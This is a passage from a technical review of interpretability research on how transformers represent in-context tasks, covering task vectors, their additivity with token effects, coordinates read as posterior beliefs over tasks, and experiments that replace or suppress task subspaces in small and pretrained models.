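When an eight-symbol chain depends on its last five tokens, sorting hidden states by task and current token leaves 77% of the variance unexplained, while sorting them by task and the last five tokens leaves 2%. Yan and colleagues conclude that the theory holds for any finite memory if the test uses a block of tokens of the right length.

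The 2% unexplained share may be too low. With eight symbols there are 8⁵ = 32,768 blocks of five tokens, which makes 98,304 cells for three tasks. A cell with only one state has no measured scatter, and with n independent states per cell, the measured scatter is on average 1 − 1/n of the true value. Using longer blocks can therefore lower the unexplained share even if the extra tokens are irrelevant. To avoid this, a researcher could compute the cell means from half of the sequences and measure the scatter in the other half.

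It is also unclear how much this model had learned about its tasks. A sequence contains fewer than 200 transitions, so it rarely repeats a block of five symbols. As a result, Yan and colleagues could not usefully compare the model with their ideal predictors at this memory length. If the recent tokens alone determine the hidden state, the 2% is not evidence that the task determines it.

The chains with two symbols provide better evidence. A memory of five gives only 32 blocks, so the cells are much easier to fill, and the unexplained share still falls from 65% to 17%. But interaction accounts for a fifth of the variation between the cells, so in these chains a longer block restores stability much better than it restores additivity.

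Comparing positions helps identify the cause of unexplained variance. For eight-symbol chains with a memory of one, unexplained variance fell from 36% in the middle of the sequence to 16% at the end, which suggests that the model was still inferring the task in the middle. With a memory of five, it was 77% at both positions when the test accounted for only the current token, because more context doesn't help if the test leaves out tokens that the hidden state depends on.

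### The bracket language

In the planted bracket language, a task is a balanced string of 20 brackets scattered among random symbols, and no fixed number of recent tokens is enough to explain the hidden state. Yan and colleagues grouped the hidden states by task and the last three brackets. The share this grouping left unexplained was near zero at some points in the string but rose to nearly 1 where a bracket had to match one from much earlier.

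These spikes are hard to interpret. The task is the complete string, so the task and the number of brackets so far determine the bracket history. If the hidden state mainly reflects that history, grouping hidden states by task and bracket count should leave little of their variation unexplained.

In a second measurement, Yan and colleagues took 64 strings and compared hidden states after the same number of brackets, from 7 to 18. Grouping the states by how many brackets were still open left 58–84% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, while grouping them by the exact sequence of brackets so far left only 2–4%. The model therefore keeps a nearly complete record of the brackets instead of a short summary.

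They confirmed this by reading the record from the last layer. They projected each hidden state onto two dimensions and trained a small classifier to identify the sequence of brackets. After seven brackets there are 35 possible sequences but only four possible numbers of open brackets. The classifier picked the right sequence 98.6% of the time.

This record may contain more information than prediction requires. If all 16,796 strings were equally likely, the number of brackets so far and the number still open would be enough to make the best prediction, because the possible ways to finish the string depend only on those two numbers. If the training data contain only some of the strings, the exact history also helps, because it narrows down which string is in progress. The experiment shows what this model stores, but not that every model would have to store it.

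A task average here depends heavily on which positions it includes. The brackets appear at a rate of one in four positions, so the string is complete after about 80 positions on average. Averaging earlier positions mixes different stages of the string, and the result may not resemble the state at any of them. Averaging only later positions avoids this problem, but the result describes the state after the task is finished.

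Some language tasks also require the model to keep track of its progress. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) asked Llama-3-8B to turn descriptions of cars into records listing the colour, city and model. They copied single hidden states from a prompt with demonstrations into a prompt without them. States from just before the colour and just before the city each helped the model produce the item that came next. An average over the whole record would mix these states.

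### Tests in natural language

Yan and colleagues did not run these tests on pretrained models. They note that testing additivity directly in those models would need reliable estimates of the interaction over a large set of real tokens.

A limited test is still possible with the word tasks. The current token in these tasks is always the colon, so the query word can replace the current token as the second factor. A researcher could choose 50 adjectives and use each as the query for French translation, Spanish translation and antonyms. With 20 random sets of demonstrations for each of the 150 pairs of task and adjective, this would take 3,000 prompts. Scatter within a pair would show how much the choice of demonstrations affects the hidden state, and the interaction between task and query word would show whether the word's effect differs by task. The result would apply only to these words and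 tasks.

An additional persona experiment by Yan and colleagues suggests that such interactions occur. The experiment gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a series of questions about whether it would say a given statement, with answers that fit the "psychopathy" persona, and then asked about a new statement. At layer 12, the hidden states for 12 new statements converged on the same point as the number of examples grew. At layer 32, they split into two groups, depending on whether the persona would accept or deny the statement. The answer depends on both persona and statement, so the split resembles the late interaction in the Markov model. However, the evidence is a two-dimensional plot, which does not measure the interaction share.

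### Does the task vector stay the same across formats?

The format of the prompt could also interact with the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. They used function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of a few attention heads, in four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

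For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. Within one format, the vectors for different relations were very similar in Llama 3.1 70B, with an average cosine of 0.90. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) had found a similar pattern, in which function vectors from open-ended prompts in both languages clustered by relation, but those from multiple-choice prompts formed a single cluster.

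These cosines don't rule out additivity, because the vectors were not centred. Suppose the open-ended format adds (3, 0, 0) and multiple choice adds (0, 3, 0), while antonyms add (0, 0, 1) and synonyms add (0, 0, −1). The two antonym vectors, (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), have a cosine of only 0.1, while antonyms and synonyms in the open-ended format have a cosine of 0.8. Task and format are still perfectly additive in this example, and centring within each format gives the same antonym vector, (0, 0, 1), in both formats.

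The steering vectors described earlier give stronger evidence of an interaction. Each vector was a difference within one prompt type, and the cosines between vectors from different prompt types were low.

Opiełka and colleagues also tested the vectors' effects by adding them to Llama 3.1 70B on prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations, so that for "salty" the model was inclined to answer in French. Adding the antonym vector from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts shifted the model towards French antonyms instead. The one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts had the form "(d)". An uncentred vector evidently encodes the format of the prompts it came from.

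Other attention heads were less sensitive to format. Opiełka and colleagues selected heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, and summed them. The resulting "concept vectors" raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when they came from English prompts, 54 from French prompts and 35 from multiple-choice prompts. They had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. The residual stream receives the output of both kinds of heads, so an average hidden state probably contains a part that depends on the format and a part that does not.

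Function vectors can be similar without being interchangeable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested how well function vectors from one prompt template worked in another. Task identity alone explained 40–58% of the variance in accuracy, and adding the cosine similarity between the two templates' vectors raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points.

The form of the answer matters too. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), activations transferred well between different tasks only if the answers had the same structure, such as a single word or a repeated word. Transfer rates were 95–100% between two versions of a sentiment task, one with the labels "positive" and "negative" and the other with "good" and "bad". If one task in a basis has one-word answers and another has two-word answers, the difference between their averages may partly represent answer length. Using tasks with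 the same answer form would avoid this problem.

### Instructions and demonstrations

A prompt can also describe a task with instructions instead of showing examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* compared the two methods on about 50 tasks by selecting the 20 attention heads that mattered most for each method. The two sets shared only four heads in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in Llama-3.2-3B. Both overlaps are still well above chance. Two random selections of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 heads on average.

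Function vectors from instructions and from demonstrations both improved accuracy, and adding both usually worked better than adding either alone. This suggests they carry different information, but in some models, adding the same vector twice helped about as much as adding both.

The study found no common representation, but it tested only function vectors, not whole hidden states. Two very different sets of heads could still produce similar task directions in the residual stream. A researcher could test this by ending both kinds of prompt with the same query and colon, computing centred averages separately for each kind, and comparing the resulting task vectors. The angles between them would be evidence that the task vector depends on how the prompt presents the task only if they were clearly larger than the angles between vectors from two halves of the same data.

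## Reading the coordinates as the model's belief about the task

Stability and additivity describe hidden states after a long context, when the text leaves little doubt about the task. Yan and colleagues make two stronger claims about hidden states early in a sequence, when several tasks are still possible. The *mixture claim* is that a state is approximately a weighted mixture of the task vectors plus a token effect, with weights that are nonnegative and sum to one. The *posterior claim* is that each weight is also approximately the posterior probability of its task. If both hold, the task coordinates of a single hidden state show roughly how probable each task is, given the text so far.

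### What the two claims predict

As a formula, the mixture claim is

h ≈ m̄ + β₁θ₁ + … + β_Kθ_K + νₐ,

where νₐ is the token effect. Coordinates that sum to one always exist, so that part of the claim cannot fail. But the state could have a large component outside the task subspace even after we subtract the token effect, or some of its coordinates could be clearly negative. With three tasks, the claim puts the state inside the triangle whose corners are the task averages.

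The posterior claim also predicts where in the triangle the state lies. Suppose the tasks are two equally likely coins, which land heads with probability 0.8 and 0.4, and the sequence so far is heads, heads, tails. The first coin produces this sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 and the second with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. The posterior for the first coin is therefore 0.128/(0.128 + 0.096) = 0.57, and the probability that the next flip is heads is 0.57 × 0.8 + 0.43 × 0.4 = 0.63. If both claims hold, the hidden state has coordinates of 0.57 and 0.43.

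The same calculation works in the artificial settings, where the three training tasks are equally likely at the start. For dice, the posterior depends only on how often each face has appeared. For Markov chains, it depends on the transitions but not on the first symbol, because every chain starts from the same uniform distribution. For regression, let E be the sum of squared errors that a task's weights make on the earlier pairs. With a noise variance of 0.25, the task's posterior is proportional to exp(−2E), so a task whose E is 1 lower than another's is about 7.4 times as probable.

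### Making the coordinates nonnegative

Least-squares coordinates can be negative, so Yan and colleagues turn them into probabilities by replacing them with the nearest list of nonnegative numbers that sums to one. They subtract the same amount from every coordinate and set negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the total is one. For (1.1, 0.2, −0.3), the amount is 0.15, and the result is (0.95, 0.05, 0).

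"Nearest" here means nearest in coordinates, so if the task vectors are unevenly spread, the result may not be the mixture closest to the hidden state itself. The step can also hide a poor match. For example, it turns the coordinates (3, −1, −1), which describe a state far outside the triangle, into (1, 0, 0), which looks like certainty about the first task. A comparison with the posterior is therefore more convincing if it also works without this step.

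### Agreement with the exact posterior

Yan and colleagues tested the mixture claim on their three-task models by fitting each state with a nonnegative mixture of task vectors and a token effect. The R² was close to 1 at most layers and positions. It was lower early in the sequence and in the late layers of the regression and Markov models. In the last two Markov layers, it levelled off at 0.60 and 0.52, close to the results in the previous section, where separate task and token effects explained 58% and 49% of the variance in the same layers.

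The token effect contributes to this R², unlike the projection R² of earlier sections. At layer 3 of the Markov model, the fit had an R² of 0.90 with the real task vectors and 0.58 with random vectors of the same length. A moderately high R² is therefore weak evidence that the task vectors matter.

The comparison with the posterior separates real vectors from random ones much better. In all three settings, the average coordinates followed the exact posterior closely as the context grew. Early positions are the more demanding test, because late in a sequence the coordinate and the posterior of the correct task are both near one. The match also held without the nonnegativity step, at layer 3 for dice and Markov chains and layer 9 for regression.

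Average coordinates could follow the posterior even if no single state were a mixture. If 60% of the states lay exactly at one task's average and 40% at another's, the mean coordinates would be 0.6 and 0.4. Yan and colleagues therefore also compared the two position by position at layer 3 of the Markov model:

| Measure | Task vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Average Hellinger distance between coordinates and posterior | 0.11 | 0.61 |
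| Positions where both rank the same task first | 100% | 72% |
| R² when predicting the posterior from the coordinates | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The distance between (0.50, 0.50) and (0.65, 0.35) is 0.11, as is the distance between (1, 0) and (0.976, 0.024), so the same change in probability produces a larger distance near certainty. Random vectors rank the right task first 72% of the time, so a correct top ranking can mean little. With only three tasks, random directions may match two of them by luck.

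Surprisingly, the coordinates matched the posterior even better in the last layers, including the Markov layer where the mixture fit was only 0.52. The coordinates depend only on the part of the state inside the task subspace, and that part can track the posterior accurately even when much of the state is devoted to the coming prediction. A close match between the coordinates and the posterior is therefore not evidence for the mixture claim, which needs a separate test.

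### What the theorem proves

Yan and colleagues also prove that if the hidden states at some layer are exact mixtures with posterior weights, they contain enough information for Bayesian prediction. Two more transformer blocks and a suitable output step can then approximate that prediction as closely as desired.

In the proof, attention does nothing in the added blocks, and their MLPs do all the work. The first MLP has one hidden unit for every pairing of task and token, so it needs 18 units for three tasks and six symbols. The unit for task k and token a computes

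max(0, αₖ + [1 if a is the current token, otherwise 0] − 1),

where αₖ is the posterior of task k. The result is αₖ if a is the current token and 0 if it is not. The MLP then multiplies each unit's value by the next-token probabilities for that pairing and adds up the results. In the coin example, the units for "tails" have the values 0.57 and 0.43, and the sum gives the 0.63 for heads. The second MLP approximates the logarithms of these probabilities, which the output step converts back into probabilities.

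The theorem assumes a network without layer normalisation, although the trained models use it. It also assumes that every possible next token has a probability above some minimum, and that a single linear map can remove the average state at each position without changing the task and token vectors. Finally, the task and token vectors must be linearly independent, so the hidden state needs at least as many dimensions as there are tasks and tokens combined. The proof uses uncentred vectors because centred ones sum to zero and so cannot be independent. The small models meet the size requirement, with 128 dimensions for three tasks and six symbols, but a language model with a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions does not.

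The result shows what a transformer can compute. It does not show that training produces the added blocks, that trained models meet the assumptions, or that accurate prediction requires states of this form. The evidence that trained models contain posterior weights comes from the measurements above, and testing whether later layers use those weights requires experiments that edit the states.

### Word tasks in 12 pretrained models

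Yan and colleagues tested whether the largest coordinate identifies the task in the prompt, using the selected layer of each of their 12 pretrained models. The basis covered five word tasks: English to French, antonyms, past tense, plurals, and the country of a landmark. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. After one demonstration, the largest coordinate was correct for 18–32% of prompts, depending on the model. After four demonstrations it was correct for at least 97%, and after 20 it was correct for all of them.

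The rapid rise resembles a posterior settling on one task, but the result after one demonstration does not fit well. For someone who knew the five options, a single pair such as "run: ran" would already point strongly to the past tense. The model may be spreading probability over many more tasks than these five. The short prompt could also explain the result. The task vectors come from prompts with 20 demonstrations, and if all short prompts share an offset, the same coordinate may be largest whatever the task. With five equally common tasks, the largest coordinate would then match the correct task 20% of the time. Centring at matched context length, as Yan and colleagues did for personas, would remove such an offset.

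### Personas, in answers and in hidden states

Personas provide a second test in pretrained models, because researchers can compare the hidden states with the model's answers. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used only the answers. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, after up to 128 example answers that fit a persona such as psychopathy or narcissism. They treated the probability of the persona-consistent answer as the model's belief in the persona and described it with

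log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m.

Here N is the number of examples, b represents the prior, and γ and α determine how evidence accumulates. The last term represents steering, in which the researchers add m times a persona direction to the hidden states. Steering shifts the log odds by the same amount at every N, as a different prior would. With the invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the persona becomes more likely than not after 16 examples. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds reduces this to 9 examples.

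Across five personas, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual answer probabilities. The formula describes the behaviour well, but this is not direct evidence of Bayesian computation. It has four fitted parameters, describes averages over many prompts, and allows only two possibilities, the persona or its absence. If examples were independent and equally informative, Bayes' rule would also require α = 0. Bigelow and colleagues allow other values of α because earlier work had found that evidence accumulates more slowly than this in language models.

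Yan and colleagues looked for the same belief in the hidden states. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first-person statements from one of three personas and computed the coordinates at layer 6. For contexts with psychopathy statements, the averages over three sequences were:

| Number of statements | Psychopathy | Interest in science | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
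| 4 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 128 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.07 |

The other two personas behaved similarly, with final coordinates of 1.04 for interest in science and 0.90 for agreeableness. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correct persona's coordinate rose from 0.33 to an average of 0.96.

Neither end of this rise is much evidence of the model's certainty. The coordinate has to start at ⅓ because the prompts for all three personas are identical when they contain no statements. It ends near one partly because the persona vectors also come from contexts of 128 statements, so new contexts of that length should be near them even if the model remained unsure. If Yan and colleagues had built the vectors from contexts of 64 statements, the coordinate would probably have been near one at 64 statements instead of 0.73.

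The values in between rise too slowly for each statement to be counted as independent evidence. If the coordinate is read as a probability, the first statement raises the odds for psychopathy from 0.5 to 0.67, a factor of 4/3. If every statement did the same, the odds after 64 would be about 50 million to one, but a coordinate of 0.73 corresponds to odds of only 2.7 to one. The slow growth fits the discounting in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. It would also occur if the coordinate measured the strength of a persona signal that builds up gradually, rather than a probability.

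Yan and colleagues then repeated the experiment in the question-and-answer form with five personas. In the last layer of the Llama model, the coordinate for the correct persona rose from 0.20 to about 0.7 as the number of examples grew. Across these example counts, the coordinate had a correlation of 0.92 with the log odds of the persona-consistent answer, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the correlation was 0.97. However, both quantities increase with the number of examples, so they would tend to be correlated even if they were otherwise unrelated. A stricter test would compare prompts with the same number of examples and check whether a higher coordinate goes with higher log odds of the persona-consistent answer.

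The coordinate may stay lower in this form because the answers are less informative than the statements. Yan and colleagues suggest that a "yes" to a statement from one of five personas can identify that persona, giving about 2.3 bits of information, while a "no" rules out only one of the five, giving about 0.3 bits.

Calling these coordinates a belief is an interpretation. "Belief" has an exact meaning in the artificial settings, where the coordinates can be compared with a known posterior. Personas and word tasks have no exact posterior, because nobody knows which alternatives the model distinguishes or how common each was in its training text. Yan and colleagues therefore call their persona results qualitative evidence. The coordinates must also sum to one over the tasks the researcher included. If the model favours a task outside the basis, no coordinate can represent it, though a low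 projection R² may indicate that something is missing.

### Prompts that mix tasks

Mixed prompts show more clearly how a coordinate can differ from a posterior. Yan and colleagues also gave the Llama model 32 statements, some from the psychopathy persona and some from the interest-in-science persona. The psychopathy coordinate rose almost linearly with the proportion of psychopathy statements (correlation 0.985). They take this as evidence that the coordinates are graded rather than jumping from one persona to another.

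A posterior over which single persona wrote all the statements would stay near 0 or 1 except when the mixture was almost even. Suppose each statement is twice as likely to come from its own persona as from the other. With 24 psychopathy statements and 8 about science, the odds for psychopathy are 2²⁴/2⁸ = 65,536 to one. With the numbers reversed, the odds for science are the same. A linear response looks more like an average over the statements. It could also be a posterior over speakers who combine both traits to different degrees, but then the three coordinates would not be the probabilities of three separate personas.

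Splicing together sequences from two tasks in the small dice or Markov models would help decide between these explanations. The posterior for a spliced sequence is easy to compute and would usually favour one task strongly, even when the coordinates of an averaging model stayed near the middle.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, studied such mixtures with ordinary word and number tasks. One prompt contained addition examples in random order, 20 each with the answer in digits, English, French and Spanish, and ended with "91 + 83 →". Llama-3 70B assigned 52% probability to one of the four correct answers and between 11% and 22% to each of the others. GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B also spread their predictions over several tasks, but in different proportions. In the Qwen-1.5 family, the larger models' probabilities matched the proportions of examples more closely.

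This ability does not require training on mixed prompts. Xiong and colleagues trained a model with 86 million parameters to copy one character from a string of eight. The position of that character stayed the same within each prompt. When they gave the model a prompt with equal numbers of examples for the second and sixth positions, it assigned each answer a probability of about one half. Bayes' rule over the training tasks cannot explain this result. Each task allows only one answer, so no single task could have produced the mixed prompt, and the posterior is undefined. The training data therefore do not determine what the model should do.

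Xiong and colleagues found a similar pattern in the hidden states of Llama-3 8B. Vectors extracted from mixed prompts lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, at positions that depended on the proportions of the mix. Their plot used two axes chosen to separate the tasks, so it does not show how much of each state lay in other directions.

Patching weighted mixtures of two task vectors into the model also made it assign probability to both answers, but this reproduced only part of the effect of a real mixed prompt. Irrelevant outputs were more likely than with the real prompt, and the probabilities followed the weights less closely.

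### Belief states in hidden processes

A task stays the same throughout a sequence, but a model may also need to track something that changes from token to token. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes, in which an unseen state changes at random and influences which token appears. The *belief state* is the probability of each unseen state given the tokens so far. A task posterior is the special case in which the unseen state is the task and never changes.

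For a process with three unseen states, the exact belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the belief state from the 64 numbers in the model's last hidden state, and the predictions reproduced the fractal. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, all predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary data.

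This regression is fitted to the correct beliefs, whereas task averages use only task labels. In the dice and Markov models, the task coordinates agree with the posterior even though the averaging procedure does not fit them to it, which makes this a harder test in that respect.

Another of their processes produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Different belief states can lead to the same prediction for the next bit, so the last layer can represent those states identically. Shai and colleagues could not recover the belief states well from any single layer, but they could from all layers together. A task posterior might also be spread across layers, in which case the coordinates at the best single layer would miss part of it.

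Like the task coordinates, these results show that information is present, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the model uses it to update its beliefs. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the three-bit process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so accurate prediction does not require a linear representation.

A model may also have to track several things at once. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent hidden processes into one sequence in which each token encoded the outputs of all five. Representing beliefs about every combination would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but representing beliefs about each process separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10. By the end of training, about 10 dimensions contained 95% of the variance in the model's activations.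 Larger models, which had room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

If pretrained models also separate independent properties, one set of task coordinates can be ambiguous. Suppose a prompt is in French or Spanish, and its format is an open question or multiple choice. If language and format have separate effects on the hidden state that are equally large and perpendicular, the averages for the four combinations form a square. A state at its centre could be an equal mixture of French open questions and Spanish multiple choice, or of Spanish open questions and French multiple choice. The pseudoinverse would give each combination a coordinate of ¼, although the model might assign zero probability to two of them. The state does determine separate coordinates for language and format, which here are ½ for each language and ½ for each format.

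## Intervening to see whether the model uses the subspace

A hidden state can contain information that later layers don't use. Suppose a state has two numbers, both +1 when the task is English to French and −1 when it is antonyms, and the later layers use only the second. Either number is enough to identify the task, and both have the same weight in the task vectors after averaging. But changing the first has no effect on the output. The first number might be left over from an earlier step of the computation. A direction can also go unused because later layers get the same information elsewhere, for instance by attending to the demonstrations again.

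The coordinates match the posterior, but they may not affect the model's predictions. To test whether they do, researchers edit hidden states while the model runs and check whether its predictions change as expected.

### Two edits

The first edit replaces the part of the state inside the task subspace with a mixture of the researcher's choice. With weights α₁, …, α_K that sum to one, the new state is

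h′ = m̄ + α₁θ₁ + … + α_Kθ_K + (I − P)(h − m̄).

The last term is the part of the centred state outside the subspace, which the intervention leaves unchanged. In the earlier four-number example, the state (4.1, 1.6, 2.3, 0.5) had coordinates of 0.7 for French, 0.2 for antonyms and 0.1 for the past tense. Changing these to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 gives (2.3, 1.6, 4.1, 0.5). The fourth number stays the same because it lies outside the plane.

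The second edit suppresses the subspace:

h′ = h − γPh.

Setting γ = 1 removes the state's component in the subspace, and a larger γ reverses the component's sign. If the grand mean had no component in the plane, γ = 2 would change the coordinates just as reversing every task vector did earlier, so a state that indicated French would mainly indicate the past tense. The formula projects the whole state, not the centred one, so it also changes any part of the grand mean in the subspace.

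Replacement tests whether changing the mixture is enough to change the predictions as expected, while suppression tests whether the predictions depend on the subspace at all.

### Replacing the mixture

Yan and colleagues tried replacement on their small models with three tasks. At every position, they drew random weights, edited the state at one layer (layer 3 in the Markov model) and let the remaining layers run. They then compared the model's prediction with the correct prediction for a posterior equal to those weights. For the two coins from the previous section, if the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, the correct probability of heads is 50%, whatever the earlier flips were.

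For dice and Markov chains, the error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the target is 50% heads, a prediction of 80% has a divergence of 0.22 and a prediction of 67% has a divergence of 0.06. Replacement reduced the average divergence from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. In regression, the root-mean-square error fell from 2.8 to 1.1. The correct outputs for a typical task have a standard deviation of about 2.4 before noise, so an error of 1.1 is still considerable. Some of it may come from the unedited part of the state, which reflects the real context.

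The model's output depends on the proportions of the mixture as well as on its largest component. The results above could arise even if the model picked only the task with the largest weight, but then steering to that task alone would work as well as steering to the full mixture. In the Markov model, steering to the most likely task gave a divergence of 0.092, compared with 0.062 for the mixture. The difference is modest because one task dominates many of the random mixtures. Yan and colleagues also computed the ideal prediction for the most likely task from the true probabilities, without running the model. This prediction matched the target only near the corners of the triangle, while the edited model's error was low throughout.

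### Keeping the plane and changing the vectors

Replacement can also test whether each task vector is matched to the right task, which projection R² cannot. Yan and colleagues repeated the Markov experiment with sets of vectors that span the same plane but match the tasks to different directions in it.

| Vectors used for replacement | Average KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|
| No edit | 0.233 |
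| Correct task vectors | 0.062 |
| All three rotated by 30° | 0.075 |
| All three rotated by 60° | 0.112 |
| Two swapped | 0.143 |
| All three relabelled | 0.198 |
| 12 random rotations | 0.143 (range 0.067–0.215) |

The error grows as the vectors move away from their correct places, so the individual vectors matter as well as the plane they span. If the edit worked only by erasing the original task and leaving no task in its place, all the edited rows would have about the same error.

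Even the relabelled vectors did better than no edit, because an unedited state late in a sequence lies near the corner of its own task, far from most random targets. If the targets are spread evenly over the triangle, the average squared distance between the target weights and the actual coordinates is 0.83 for a state at a corner, 0.50 with all three tasks relabelled, and 0.33 with two swapped. The measured errors follow the same order. Part of the fall from 0.233 to 0.062 therefore comes from moving the state away from its corner, so the swapped and relabelled vectors are a fairer comparison for the correct ones than no edit.

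Another control used random vectors of the same length as the task vectors. These random vectors usually lie almost entirely outside the plane. The divergence fell only from 0.231 to 0.223, so disturbing the state in arbitrary directions barely moves the predictions towards the target.

Vectors found by clustering without task labels worked as well as the averages (divergence 0.063) if the clustering accounted for the current token. If it did not, the divergence was 0.093, because the main directions of variation mixed task and token.

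### Suppressing the subspace

Yan and colleagues tested suppression on models trained with many minor tasks. These models can also predict unfamiliar tasks from the context. They reported the damage as a share of the benefit from context, meaning the drop in loss that the context produces. If the context lowers a model's loss from 1.8 to 1.3, an edit that raises the loss by 0.25 removes 50% of the benefit. The figures below are averages over the middle layers.

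| Setting | Layers | γ | Main tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 1–4 | 1.5 | 211% | 12% |
| Markov chains | 2–4 | 2.5 | 132% | 13% |
| Regression | 9–12 | 2 | 84% | −1% |

A loss above 100% means that the model predicts worse than it would without any context. Plain removal should leave the model without information about the task, but a γ of 1.5 to 2.5 goes further and can make the state indicate the wrong task. The size of γ does not fully explain the losses, because dice had the smallest γ and the largest loss. The results suggest that the main tasks depend on the subspace, but they do not measure how much of the task information it contains.

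The edit did little harm to performance on unfamiliar tasks, so it does not simply break the model. But the edit may also be smaller for these tasks, because their states lie mostly outside the task subspace and h − γPh changes a state in proportion to its component inside. The result is still consistent with the claim that predictions for unfamiliar tasks rely on other directions, but the smaller edit makes the contrast with familiar tasks less surprising.

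The contrast also depends on the layer. In the regression model, suppressing the subspace at layers 1–5 harmed performance on both main and unfamiliar tasks. The harm to unfamiliar tasks fell to about zero only from layer 8 onwards.

### Suppressing directions outside the subspace

Yan and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, looking for directions that unfamiliar tasks need and main tasks do not:

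1. Set aside the task subspace and most of the directions that encode the current token. Suppressing the token would harm predictions for almost any task.
2. In the remaining space, use gradient ascent to find a few directions whose suppression most increases the loss on minor tasks. They used six directions for dice and Markov chains and two for regression.
3. Suppress these directions on new sequences from the main tasks and from unfamiliar ones.
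4. Suppress the same number of random directions from the remaining space, with the same γ, as a control.

They searched with minor tasks because the model has to infer these from the context too.

On the unfamiliar tasks, suppressing the chosen directions removed 96% of the benefit from context for dice, almost 100% for Markov chains and 85% for regression. The main tasks lost only 2–4%, and suppressing random directions removed 2–3%. The random control rules out that over-subtracting any few directions would do this much damage, but it is a weak comparison because the search was designed to find damaging directions. The small effect on the main tasks is stronger evidence, because the search used no data from them and did nothing to protect them beyond setting aside the task and token directions.

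Together, the two experiments show what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, in which each edit impairs a different ability and spares the other. If the model were merely fragile, either edit would make it fail on both kinds of task.

In the dice model's last layer, the frequencies of the rolls so far predicted the hidden state's components along these directions with an R² of 0.88. In the last two Markov layers, the current token, its position and the frequencies of what had followed that token earlier gave an R² of 0.79–0.85. Predicting by counting requires these quantities. In the first three Markov layers, the same measurements explained almost nothing (R² of 0.01–0.04), although suppressing the directions there did at least half as much damage as erasing the whole benefit from context. The early layers therefore store something along these directions that is not a simple linear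 function of those counts.

The separation is weaker at the end of the network. At the last Markov layer, suppressing the chosen directions degraded the main tasks by about 113% and unfamiliar tasks by about 65%, presumably because both share the directions that encode the upcoming prediction.

Another version of the intervention avoids over-subtraction by removing a single direction completely. For eight-symbol Markov chains, this raised the loss on unfamiliar tasks by at most 0.03 nats with a memory of one and by up to 0.28 nats with a memory of three. Removing random directions had almost no effect in either case. A single direction therefore matters little for chains with a memory of one, and the large effects above depend on suppressing several directions with a γ above one.

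Yan and colleagues had chosen the middle layers partly by looking at where the interventions worked best, which could exaggerate the results. They therefore fixed the layers in advance, redrew all the data under three new random seeds, and repeated both experiments for dice and Markov chains. Suppressing the task subspace worsened performance on the main tasks by 177% for dice and 130% for Markov chains, while the random control again worsened it by about 3%. The same dissociation appeared under every seed. They did not repeat the regression experiment.

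The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. For regression layers 9–12, the damage to unfamiliar tasks from the searched directions is about 130–175% in the layer-by-layer results, but the reported average for those layers is 85%.

### Patching and swapping in pretrained models

Yan and colleagues did not edit the pretrained models, and they describe their evidence from those models as observational. The early experiments on GPT-J and similar models did involve interventions, but these patched or added whole hidden states, so they could not show which part of a state mattered.

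Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, edited a subspace of Llama-3-8B. They took 34 relations, such as country to capital, from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt had 12 demonstrations of one relation, and they tested each relation on 90 queries that were not among the demonstrations. They also ran the model on each query with a baseline prompt that did not convey the relation. The paper describes this baseline as having shuffled answers in one place and no demonstrations in another.

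To choose a layer, they copied the complete hidden state at the end of the query from the clean run into the baseline run. This had almost no effect up to layer 14, began to help between layers 15 and 20, and became much more effective after layer 21. They chose layer 30 of 32.

Their basis does not come from averages. For each clean prompt, they paired the hidden state h with y, the vector that the output step uses to score the first token of the correct answer. Over n prompts, they computed the cross-covariance matrix

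C = (1/n) Σ hᵢyᵢᵀ,

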